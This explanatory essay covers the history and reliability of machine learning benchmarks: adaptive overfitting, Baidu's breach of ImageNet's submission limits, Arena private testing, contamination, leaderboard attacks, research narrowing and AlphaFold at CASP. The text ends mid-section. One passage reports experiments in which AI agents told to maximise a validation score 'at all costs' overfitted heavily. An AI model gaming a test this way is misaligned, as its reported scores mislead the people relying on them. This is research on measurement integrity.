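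Their own explanation is that a successful method usually has a short description, a line or two giving the type of network, its size and the training procedure. A description that short cannot record the peculiarities of thousands of test examples.

They tested this with AI agents, which have the advantage that a fresh copy has no memory of an earlier copy's work. One agent developed models for up to several hundred rounds, using its scores on a validation set to decide what to try next. Another agent summarised the resulting method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent received only this summary and the training data. Across eight datasets, the first agent set a new record 41 times. In 38 of those cases, the third agent's models came within 5 percent of the first agent's result or beat it.

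In another test, Bertran and colleagues told the first agent only whether each model had beaten the previous best, not its score. The agent did as well as before or slightly better on all eight datasets. It made at most seven improvements in 50 attempts, which allows about 14 million possible histories at the seventh improvement. The margin depends on the logarithm of that number, so with 5,000 validation examples it is only 4.7 points. A sharper calculation for five of the datasets gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the real gaps were all smaller.

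The researchers also tested the explanation by giving agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. The agents overfitted heavily at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A short summary, this time of up to 128 tokens, failed to reproduce the result in all 38 cases, as the explanation predicts. It also failed in 6 of the other 64, so failure to reproduce was a good but imperfect sign of heavy overfitting.

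Two problems limit what the experiment can explain. The formal guarantee for summaries is loose, allowing an error of about 14 points for a 32-token summary with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a test set of 10,000 examples. The summaries are also short partly because the agent reading them already has extensive background knowledge of machine learning, including methods that people developed on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. If those people overfitted, that knowledge could reflect some of the overfitting, and the experiment would not detect it. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that an agent memorised test data during its original training, and recommend repeating the work with data collected afterwards.

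### Baidu's thirty accounts

Even a small bias can decide who comes first. After the 2014 competition, ImageNet's organisers kept a server open so that researchers could score new methods against the secret test answers. The rule was that "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week" (ImageNet, 2015). The organisers later found that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. In March the team made more than 40 submissions in five days (ImageNet, 2015).

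Baidu had just announced a top-5 error of 4.58 percent, 0.22 points lower than Google's 4.8 percent. Some of this lead could have been luck. With 100,000 test images, chance alone would typically move a score at this level by about 0.07 points. If a team submitted 200 equally good and independent methods, the best would on average look about 0.18 points better than it was. Baidu's entries were probably variations on one system and made many of the same mistakes, so it should have gained less by picking the best. But the organisers pointed out that the team could also have used the scores to choose what to develop next, an advantage that is harder to estimate.

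The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised but later said that management had requested the apology and that the allegation of cheating was baseless. In AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), Wu argues that the limit applied to each person, so the five authors could have made about 260 submissions, but admits exceeding even that limit twice. The rule's wording leaves some room for Wu's reading, but that reading does not explain why five people would need 30 accounts. Baidu's own inquiry found that a team leader had told junior engineers to break the rule, and the company dismissed Wu. The organisers asked the team not to submit anything for 12 months.

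The episode is consistent with the reassuring results from Recht and Kaggle. A bias of a tenth of a point hardly affects an estimate of the field's progress, but it matters a great deal when companies are competing for a record with a margin of two-tenths of a point.

### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can get a similar advantage without breaking any rule if a leaderboard allows private testing. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and then Arena, ranks language models by having people vote for the better of two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

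LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they develop more models. It also dismisses the difference between two scores for the same model, 1069 and 1054, as statistical noise, since each score has a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more. LMArena is probably right about the noise, but the same noise makes private testing valuable. If the margin is a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 20 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would on average appear about 20 points better than it really was. Companies that can afford to build 27 versions would keep this advantage even if every company had the same right to test.

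The companies' access to the site's data raises a separate problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data from the Arena could improve a model's score by up to 112 percent on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions. The operators answer, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that it is "a positive thing" if the data help models satisfy millions of people. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to please the site's voters, but weaker if readers take the ranking as a measure of general ability. According to The Decoder, the study also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of 243 models without explanation, although it had officially retired only 47. Removing models can distort the ranking because the remaining models' scores depend partly on comparisons with them.

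Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Under a policy updated in April 2026, a company that publicises the score of an unreleased model must make that model available within two weeks and confirm in writing that it is the one people voted on. This prevents a company from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but does not by itself stop it from testing many versions and releasing the one with the luckiest score.

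### When nobody knows what the model has seen

In all the reassuring studies of image recognition, researchers knew what data the models had been trained on. Companies train language models on huge amounts of web text, so contamination (test data appearing in the training data) is a constant risk, even if nobody has ever looked at a score. Sculley and colleagues say that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets.

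Contamination can change rankings as well as scores, because some models will have been trained on more of the test than others. Hardt compares this to an exam in which the weaker student has crammed for the questions. One remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the task just before the test. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results then show how well the models do after this extra training, which may not be what a user wants to know. It also requires extra computing and access to the models' training process.

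Leaks can also occur in ordinary prediction contests, even with a sealed answer key, if the same information is available elsewhere. Before a contest on forecasting laboratory earthquakes, a research paper had described the test data and included a graph of them. A few teams found the paper and used it to improve their entries.

### Many tasks and no single winner

Language models can attempt almost any task, so many benchmarks combine results from dozens of tests into one ranking. These rankings may not be as stable as researchers found ImageNet's to be. Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular benchmarks of this kind can change the order of the top models.

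This can happen when a benchmark averages the models' ranks. Suppose that model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weaker models, C and D, which happen to do fairly well on the third task:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
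| Model D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed any answers. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this, but then a task with widely spread scores would count for more than one where all the models score about the same. Hardt argues more broadly that more varied tasks make a combined ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

Publishing results for each task also gives developers more information to overfit to. Allouah and Duchi worked out how much this could matter in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026). They consider a benchmark with d criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, which users may weight however they like. The organiser must accurately report the best result so far under each weighting, even if developers use these reports to choose their next model.

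With one criterion, the Ladder works because a score can set only a limited number of clear records. With several, many more models can be the best at something. Take three models with these errors on two tasks:

- Model 1: 10 percent and 90 percent
- Model 2: 40 percent and 40 percent
- Model 3: 90 percent and 10 percent

If both tasks count equally, model 2 beats model 1, and model 3 sets no record. But for a user who cares only about the second task, model 3 is the best by 30 points, so the organiser has to reveal something about all three models. The number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and each one can reveal a little more about the hidden examples.

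Allouah and Duchi prove that if the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the test set must grow with the square root of k. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million would require a test set 1.5 times as large in the first case and 10 times as large in the second. These figures assume that the organiser uses the best possible method of releasing results, such as adding carefully chosen noise. An organiser who publishes exact scores would need even more data in the worst case. In the second case, the test set must still grow with the square root of k even if the organiser announces only which model is approximately the best.

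They also attacked copies of four real language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a random rule for deciding which of two existing models would answer each question. The attacker kept the rules that seemed to do well and combined them by a vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. In one version, the attacker learned only about new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's score on each criterion if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every criterion.

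When only the overall score was released, the final entry was a false winner in 48.5 percent of trials, ranking first on the reused questions but not on new ones. Releasing the task scores raised this to 95.2 percent. On HELM Lite, a benchmark with ten tasks, the rates were 0.8 and 99.2 percent. Requiring a clear improvement before releasing anything helped but did not eliminate the difference. With a required margin of half a point, the rates on another of the benchmarks were 8.4 percent with the overall score and 66.8 percent with the task scores.

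This weakens the idea that researchers are safe if they respond only to clear improvements, because with many criteria there are too many clear improvements to respond to. It does not show that today's rankings are wrong. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions designed to exploit chance, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Bertran and colleagues' agents did not overfit in normal use, but they were working towards one score at a time.

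### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to keep the test secret. Kaggle does this well with sealed data, but the organiser has to set aside examples that competitors could have used for training or feedback, and outsiders cannot check those examples for mistakes. Secrecy is harder still with language models that run on a company's own computers, because the organiser has to send the company the questions. Sculley and colleagues advise treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to such a model, which would limit most secret tests to a single use.

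Limits on submissions are easy for the organiser to impose, but they slow down honest teams, and people can get around them by opening more accounts, as Baidu did. The Ladder has the same weakness when it keeps a separate record for each account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one person holds, so 30 accounts would require 30 times as much data for the same guarantee. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter version that keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard and does not depend on who owns the accounts. Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting that they question whether limits do much good. But all the contests they studied took place on a site with limits, so they could not observe what would have happened without them.

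Fresh data solve the problems of both adaptive reuse and contamination, as long as the examples really are new, but they make scores from different rounds no longer comparable. Recht and colleagues followed the original instructions as closely as they could, yet models scored more than ten points lower on their new test. Organisers can restore comparability by running old methods on the new test, which takes computing power and working copies of the old programs. Some researchers have tried to keep a benchmark challenging by continually adding examples that current models get wrong. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that progress under this system can stall after a few rounds.

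Questions about the future are even safer from leaks than CASP's unpublished structures, because the answers do not exist yet, while at least one laboratory already knows each CASP structure. But organisers have to wait for the answers, and they can use only questions that events will settle clearly. They also struggle to collect enough independent cases. A thousand questions about next month's share prices may all depend on one interest-rate decision, just as the 4,000 brain recordings in the Kaggle contest depended on seven people.

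Sculley and colleagues argue that competitions combine these defences better than any other form of evaluation, and that researchers should treat them as the "gold standard" for testing AI. Competitions regularly supply new tasks, all teams work at the same time, before anyone can study the answers, and organisers have years of experience dealing with cheating. The drawback is a loss of reproducibility, since a later researcher cannot take the same test under the same conditions. Sculley and colleagues accept this, and propose that researchers repeat the procedure with new questions and combine the results of many contests, as medical researchers do with trials.

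The argument is strongest for contamination, where a new task has an obvious advantage over one that has been on the web for years. It is less convincing as a general ranking of methods. People who worked at Kaggle wrote the paper, and most of its examples of leaks come from Kaggle contests that competent organisers had prepared. A new contest also tests only the task its organisers chose. A public funder that followed the advice would have to pay for new questions and answers every round, as TREC's sponsors did, instead of paying once for a dataset that researchers could use for a decade.

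## 2012–2026: Whether benchmarks narrowed machine learning research

Even an accurate benchmark can narrow a field. If every researcher tries to raise the same score, they may all improve the same method and neglect another that could have been cheaper, easier to explain or better with little data. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that this happened in AI, and compare the field to a farm that grows a single crop, which is very productive but gives up variety.

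### From several values to a single score

Scientists usually judge one another's work on several qualities, including accuracy, simplicity, cost and how well a theory explains the facts, and a field can take years to agree. Koch and Peterson call this organic evaluation. They contrast it with formal evaluation, which produces one or a few numbers that anyone can read immediately. Organic evaluation had failed in early AI because some researchers wanted to imitate the brain, others human reasoning or mathematical logic, and they had no agreed way to decide who was making progress. DARPA's tests of the late 1980s avoided the dispute by counting errors.

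For about 25 years after that, accuracy was the most important measure but not the only one. The first editor of the field's main journal asked for theoretical and psychological analysis as well as test results. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Several families of methods were popular in turn: decision trees around 1990, support vector machines (which separate two categories by the widest possible gap) in the mid-1990s, and certain Bayesian models, based on probabilities, in the 2000s.

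Koch and Peterson say that a top score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the leading conferences. A researcher who needs such a score is safest making a small change to the current best method, because a new approach usually scores worse at first. After AlexNet's win in 2012, the best method was nearly always a neural network. Networks kept improving as researchers made them larger and trained them on more data, a strategy known as scaling. Rival methods could not use graphics processors or huge datasets as well, so the pursuit of accuracy led most researchers to neural networks.

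Scaling was expensive, which gave large companies more influence. According to Koch and Peterson, the American government spent over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A company can predict the benefit of more data and computing power much better than that of an untested idea. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that scaling was "the path of least resistance".

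In the revised version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson describe a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks favoured deep learning because it was accurate, and deep learning made researchers more dependent on benchmarks because its models were too opaque to judge in other ways. This account is more plausible than a claim that benchmarks narrowed the field by themselves, but it is harder to test because each development is both a cause and an effect of the other.

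### Forty-five interviews and 90,000 papers

For the 2024 paper, Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including the DARPA and NIST staff who had introduced formal tests, inventors of important statistical methods, and prominent critics of deep learning. The revised version also combines interviews, archives and computational analysis, and covers AI from 1956 to 2021. The interviewees could explain their choices, but they had no way to know what the field would have done without benchmarks.

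The computational analysis in the 2024 paper covers 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. Koch and Peterson searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords related to five approaches. They used a statistical program called LiteRate to estimate how fast new papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed. Output on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly level.

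Level output is a milder result than Koch and Peterson's statement that the alternatives "effectively faded away". Suppose researchers publish 500 papers a year on a method while the field grows from 5,000 papers a year to 20,000. The method's share falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent, but its supporters may all still be working on it while newcomers choose deep learning. The method has lost influence, as Koch and Peterson say, but the field still has the knowledge and the people if it needs them.

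The count also treats neural networks as one approach, although they come in many designs. Koch and Peterson acknowledge some exploration of designs between 2012 and 2017 but see essentially no major innovation from then until 2021. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is hard to classify. In 2020, researchers built image generators called diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. They based these models on a type of network that others had designed in 2015 for medical images. The field looks narrower if one counts network designs than if one counts their uses.

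### A few datasets from twelve institutions

Koch had already studied another kind of narrowing. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers concentrated on the same datasets, using a public catalogue called Papers With Code. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets in 133 research areas, such as face recognition. For each area they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

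G = average difference in use between two datasets / (2 × average use per dataset)

A Gini coefficient of 0 means that researchers in an area use all its datasets equally, and 1 means that they all use the same one. By 2020 the median area had a coefficient of 0.60. An area with five datasets, used 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times, would have this value. The ten pairs of datasets differ by 24 uses on average, and dividing that by twice the average of 20 uses gives 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The increase was weaker in natural language processing, where the estimated change was positive or negative depending on the statistical model.

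Researchers often borrowed datasets made for other tasks, though they had alternatives. In the median area, 62.5 percent of the datasets in use were made for that area's own task, but borrowed datasets accounted for 57.8 percent of use. In image generation, only about 7 percent of papers used datasets made for that task. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses of datasets with an identifiable origin. In an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch said that each institution mostly owed its position to one or two popular datasets.

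Other studies have found similar concentration. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in each field it examined, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset chose at least one of the field's five most popular. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the top 10 percent of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all other language datasets, as did the top 5 percent in vision. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the figures were 22 percent for language and 21 percent for vision. Part of the overall inequality is therefore probably due to older datasets having had longer to attract users.

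These figures do not show that concentration did harm. Koch (2023), in *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes the scientific and ethical risks as "potential implications", not findings. The summary does give one worrying example from face recognition, where eight datasets accounted for 72.3 percent of use. The owners of two of these datasets had withdrawn them because they showed people who had not consented, but many researchers kept using them long afterwards.

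The dataset study gives only limited support to the claim that benchmarks reduced the variety of methods, because concentration on datasets is different from concentration on methods. The 2012 ImageNet contest compared very different methods on one dataset. Researchers in natural language processing moved to deep learning even though the trend towards fewer datasets was weakest in that field.

### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

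Even a field with many methods could misread what its scores mean. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper argues that a benchmark for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" likewise cannot be as general as its name suggests, because somebody has to choose a finite set of examples from a particular time and place, and adding more examples does not remove that choice.

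The choice of tasks for a benchmark can be fairly casual. For GLUE, a well-known set of language tests, the developers informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They rejected some for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward file formats, and settled on nine tasks, all in English. In 2021 Microsoft described a model's success on the follow-up test, SuperGLUE, as a milestone towards general AI.

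ImageNet's creators also made broad claims, describing their collection in 2009 as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". But 45 percent of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States, and only about 1 percent each from China and India. The objects were usually centred, unlike in many everyday scenes. Searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices. Raji and colleagues are clearly right that 90 percent accuracy on ImageNet does not mean a program can recognise 90 percent of what people see.

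Their objection is weaker when researchers use ImageNet only to choose between methods. Salaudeen and Hardt's models kept the same order on a collection with none of ImageNet's categories, which suggests that the arbitrary choice of categories did not decide which methods won. That result applies only to large collections of labelled web images. It does not show which method would be best with a hundred examples, or whether any of them is good enough for a particular use. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80 percent accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone planning to eat a mushroom would want at least 99 percent.

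Newer benchmarks still cover less than their developers claim. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that many benchmarks presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning mostly test science, engineering and especially mathematics.

### Did deep learning spread because it worked?

The simplest reply to Koch and Peterson is that researchers chose deep learning because it gave better results. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who set up Facebook's AI laboratory, made this case after two prize-winning researchers compared the field to alchemy in 2017. He said that avoiding a successful method because it lacked a theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. The case is stronger now that deep learning underlies systems that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. Koch and Peterson accept these achievements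 but object that the field had come to count only one kind of success, so a method that was easier to explain or cheaper to train could not win on those grounds.

Benchmarks have also helped outsiders defeat established methods. John Makhoul, who worked on statistical speech recognition at BBN, recalled that linguists used to dismiss it as "dumb engineering". In DARPA's 1987 test, BBN's statistical system narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon, and a year later it won easily. AlexNet, a neural network, later beat systems that used hand-designed features. Organic evaluation, without leaderboards, had earlier helped to suppress neural networks. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of early versions in 1969, the approach stayed out of favour for many years.

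However, an open test helps outsiders only once their methods are good enough to win. Lotfi and colleagues note that researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but that statistical systems, which had been tuned for years, stayed ahead until the 2010s. More support for neural networks might have brought the switch sooner, although 1990s computers would have been an obstacle under any system of evaluation.

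Researchers could sometimes publish without a winning score. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) introduced a method in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues use the story to show what scores miss, but it also shows that reviewers could still look beyond scores.

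Concentration may be one reason for the field's speed, since researchers who share a test can quickly compare and build on one another's results. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, quotes the statistician David Donoho's view that machine learning has succeeded essentially where researchers systematically applied the common task method. But shared tests are easiest to build for problems with clear answers, and machine learning may suit those problems best. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt accepts the ethical objections to benchmarks and the charge that they favour big companies, but considers it undeniable that they have driven progress. Koch and colleagues think some concentration is healthy, because a community has to use a benchmark heavily to find out whether it measures anything useful.

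### Benchmarks, results, hardware or money

Four explanations for the narrowing overlap in time, but they predict different things:

| Main cause | What researchers should observe |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Methods stay more varied where careers depend less on top scores, even with the same hardware and funding |
| Better results | People who choose methods for their own use, and never publish a score, switch just as quickly |
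| Hardware | Methods that suit graphics processors spread when the chips become available, with or without a benchmark |
| Company money | Researchers with company funding work on a narrower range of methods than others studying the same problem |

The timing suggests that benchmarks were not the only cause of the narrowing. Methods remained varied for about 25 years after DARPA's first tests, and narrowed soon after researchers gained large datasets and learned to train neural networks on graphics processors. But a test can narrow a field even without modern hardware. Raji and colleagues cite research on the 1960s, when success at chess led AI researchers to focus on searching through sequences of possible moves and to neglect other problems and approaches.

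Some evidence suggests that companies contributed to the narrowing. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 110,000 AI papers by Klinger and colleagues, who found that the variety of topics had stopped growing and that company research was less varied than academic research. Companies may have caused the narrowing, or they may just have hired people who were already working on the most promising methods. Lotfi and colleagues say only that benchmarks "plausibly" amplified the effects of computing costs, industrial organisation and agreement on effective methods. That reading of the evidence is reasonable, and more cautious than Koch and Peterson's.

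### Choosing a metric also chooses what to neglect

A public funder does not have to settle this history to see that a test favours some methods over others. Suppose that two methods have these accuracies:

| Training examples | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 85% |

If method A works better with a million training examples and method B works better with a thousand, a contest with a million examples would direct everyone to method A. A hospital with only a thousand scans of a rare disease would need method B, which few people might still be working on. The funder could have avoided this by asking entrants for a learning curve, which shows performance at different training set sizes, but it would then have had to decide how much weight to give performance on small datasets.

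The sponsor of a test also chooses what it measures. NIST spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 because the Defense Department wanted the technology. In the study by Koch and colleagues, four of the eight leading face datasets were funded entirely by companies, the American military or the Chinese government. Researchers who use such a dataset accept its sponsor's choice of faces and task.

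Lotfi and colleagues worry most about losing ideas that become valuable for a purpose nobody had in mind. They admit that no one can observe the inventions a field has missed, but compare the problem to protecting species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. The comparison supports keeping some variety but doesn't show how much to spend on it. They also say that if they are wrong, the only loss would be "some inefficiency". That understates the loss, because money for unscored work has to come from other research that might have succeeded.

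### What funders and conferences have tried

Using several metrics helps only if they are reported separately. GLUE has nine tasks, but its leaderboard ranks models by a simple average, so developers still aim for one number. CASP's separate categories worked better, because they sustained work on contact prediction until it succeeded. CASP is only one case, though, and publishing more scores also requires a larger test set.

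Rotating tasks can redirect effort, as when TREC's new tracks attracted dozens of groups. But a new task does not necessarily change what counts as success. SuperGLUE added question answering to GLUE's task types but still combined all the results into one score. *Benchmarking Is Broken*, another position paper, calls for a unified, continually updated system with quality control. That might reduce cheating, but a single system could concentrate research even further.

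The NeurIPS conference created a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues welcome it, but their results suggest that encouraging people to make datasets is not enough, because researchers often ignore existing ones. They recommend substantial funding for high-quality datasets from less wealthy institutions. Koch told AIhub that a really good dataset can cost millions of dollars.

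DARPA's early AI grants show the risks of funding unscored work separately. According to Koch and Peterson, the agency gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963 and then paid a few elite laboratories millions a year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, a recipient, recalled that students of the right people were "in", and that the leading grant holders helped DARPA plan its next projects. Programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers seemed. The system favoured insiders and made failure hard to detect, though some researchers still miss the freedom it gave them.

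Lotfi and colleagues propose time limits, later reviews, and assessment for rigour and originality instead of benchmark gains to avoid these problems. They also suggest choosing by lottery among proposals of similar quality, which the Swiss National Science Foundation has tried. They present no evidence that these measures make research more varied or more useful. A funder could test this by randomly assigning similar proposals to a scored or an unscored programme, then comparing the range of methods in each and how much other researchers used those methods ten years later.

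## 2018–2026: AlphaFold's debt to CASP and attempts to repeat it

Without such an experiment, people who argue for scored competitions often point to AlphaFold. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built the program and won CASP with it in 2018 and, by a much larger margin, in 2020. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Other scientists have since set up contests modelled on CASP in drug discovery and cell biology, and CASP's organisers have moved on to harder structures. Whether these efforts can repeat AlphaFold's success depends on how much of it came from CASP and how much from advantages that other fields lack.

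### A win in 2018 and a rout in 2020

CASP's main ranking uses the sum of each group's z-scores. For each protein, the organisers calculate how many standard deviations a group's score lies above the average for all groups, and they count anything below average as zero. A group therefore gains most by succeeding where others fail.

| | AlphaFold | Next best group |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: summed z-score, proteins without templates | 52.8 | 36.6 |
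| 2018: accurate models of 43 difficult protein parts | 24 | 14 |
| 2020: summed z-score, all proteins | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| 2020: median error in the main chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |

*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the 2018 figures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives the median errors, which leave out the worst-placed 5 percent of each protein's residues. The summed scores from the two rounds are not comparable, because the proteins and the rivals changed. But an error below 1 Å is less than the width of a carbon atom. AlphaFold's median GDT_TS in 2020 was 92.4 overall and 87.0 for the hardest proteins. Moult told Chen that the result was "so close to the experimental limit, that it was just astonishing".

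The 2018 program extended the contact prediction that had ended CASP's plateau. Its neural network estimated the probability of each possible distance between two residues, rather than only whether they touch. A separate step then bent the chain to fit these estimates as closely as possible. One weakness of this approach is that the estimates can contradict one another. If residue A is 4 Å from B, and B is 4 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 8 Å apart, but a program that treats each pair separately may put them at 12.

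For 2020 DeepMind replaced almost the whole system. The new network kept two tables, one of related sequences and one of residue pairs, and repeatedly used each to revise the other. It updated the pairs in triangles, which made such contradictions less likely. It output atom positions directly, so DeepMind could train all of it to reduce the error in the final structure. The network then took its own output as input and ran again. It also estimated its error for each residue, an ability that CASP had assessed since 2006.

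### Which inputs AlphaFold could not replace

DeepMind built AlphaFold using the measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, public databases of protein sequences, earlier academic methods, and its own staff and computers. CASP then assessed AlphaFold's predictions.

Without known structures, the network would have had nothing to learn from, and no company could have produced the archive for itself, because measuring a single structure could take years. Researchers have tried much the same deep learning methods on RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds into complex shapes, with poor results. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think the main reason is probably that the archive has far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, although RNA may also be a harder problem.

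But AlphaFold may not have needed the whole archive. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 program and retrained it from scratch. When they trained it on a random sample of 10,000 protein chains, about 7.6 percent of the training data, it was nearly as accurate as when they used all the data. The archive had passed that size long before 2018, so a shortage of structures alone cannot explain why the breakthrough took so long.

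The sequence databases were almost as important, because they contained the matching mutations that show which residues touch. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences. They also used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences that had no known structure, and added the most confident predictions to the training set.

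*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) also shows how much structure prediction depends on the databases. It tested general-purpose AI agents that write their own code to predict structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, and much worse without it.

Earlier academic methods saved DeepMind time, but a strong team could probably have reinvented some of them. Academic researchers had worked out how to find related sequences and infer from them which amino acids were in contact, and some were already predicting the distances between amino acids. Academics also caught up quickly once they knew what was possible. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which came second in 2020, heard DeepMind describe its approach at the CASP meeting. In July 2021 the group published RoseTTAFold, a network whose accuracy approached AlphaFold's, on the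 same day DeepMind published its full method.

AlphaFold's final training run took about 11 days on 128 of Google's processor cores. That figure leaves out failed experiments, but a national computing centre could have provided the machines. A university would have found it harder to keep a large team of engineers and scientists on one problem for years. DeepMind's contribution is the easiest to assess, because CASP's table shows what other groups could do at the time. In 2020 the runner-up's median error was almost three times AlphaFold's, even though rival groups could learn from DeepMind's 2018 entry. Without DeepMind, the field might have needed several more rounds to reach the same accuracy.

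No such comparison exists for CASP itself. DeepMind could have trained the same network without CASP and tested it on structures released after a cutoff date. CASP's verdict mattered most for convincing biologists. They had heard exaggerated claims about structure prediction since before 1994, and would have been justifiably suspicious of a company with a secret program. A blind test with independent assessors left them little reason to doubt the result. But DeepMind released its code in 2021, and anyone could then have checked the program on new proteins, so the verdict alone probably sped up acceptance by about a year or less.

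CASP had a larger effect before DeepMind arrived. Its organisers had defined the task, settled on a score and kept contact prediction going through ten years of poor results. A company looking for a scientific problem suited to machine learning could see what success would mean and how far away it was. It might still have chosen protein structure without CASP, since biologists already regarded it as one of the great unsolved problems. It seems that the public data made AlphaFold possible, while CASP, the academic methods and DeepMind's resources mainly affected when it appeared.

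### Complexes improve and then progress stalls

DeepMind did not enter the 2022 round, but many other groups entered systems built on its code. The largest gains were in predicting complexes, in which several protein chains fit together. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* describes a joint test on 37 complexes with CAPRI, a related experiment for protein interactions. On average, about 70 groups submitted models for each complex.

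CASP scores a complex partly by the contacts between its chains, combining TREC's two measures, precision and recall, into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If two chains touch at 50 points and a model predicts 40 contacts, 36 of them correctly, its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.72 and its F1 is 0.80. In the 2024 round, the best model of each complex had an average F1 of about 0.80. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the large rise in scores between 2020 and 2022 to AlphaFold's methods. The smaller rise in 2024 may partly reflect easier targets.

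By CASP16, predictors had little left to gain on single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one entrant predicted the right fold for every part of every protein. In CASP's *groups analysis*, the top two entries, both from the same laboratory, had average GDT_TS scores of 87.61 and 87.56. Most of the remaining difficulty was in large proteins. Of the 21 cases where the best model scored below 90, only 3 came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues.

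The measured structures used to score predictions also contain experimental errors, so a perfect prediction would not score 100. In 2024 an assessor compared predictions with the raw experimental data and suggested possible corrections to three of the measured structures. Rankings of single-protein methods may now partly reflect such errors, just as ImageNet rankings partly reflected errors in its labels.

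Other categories were much further from experimental accuracy:

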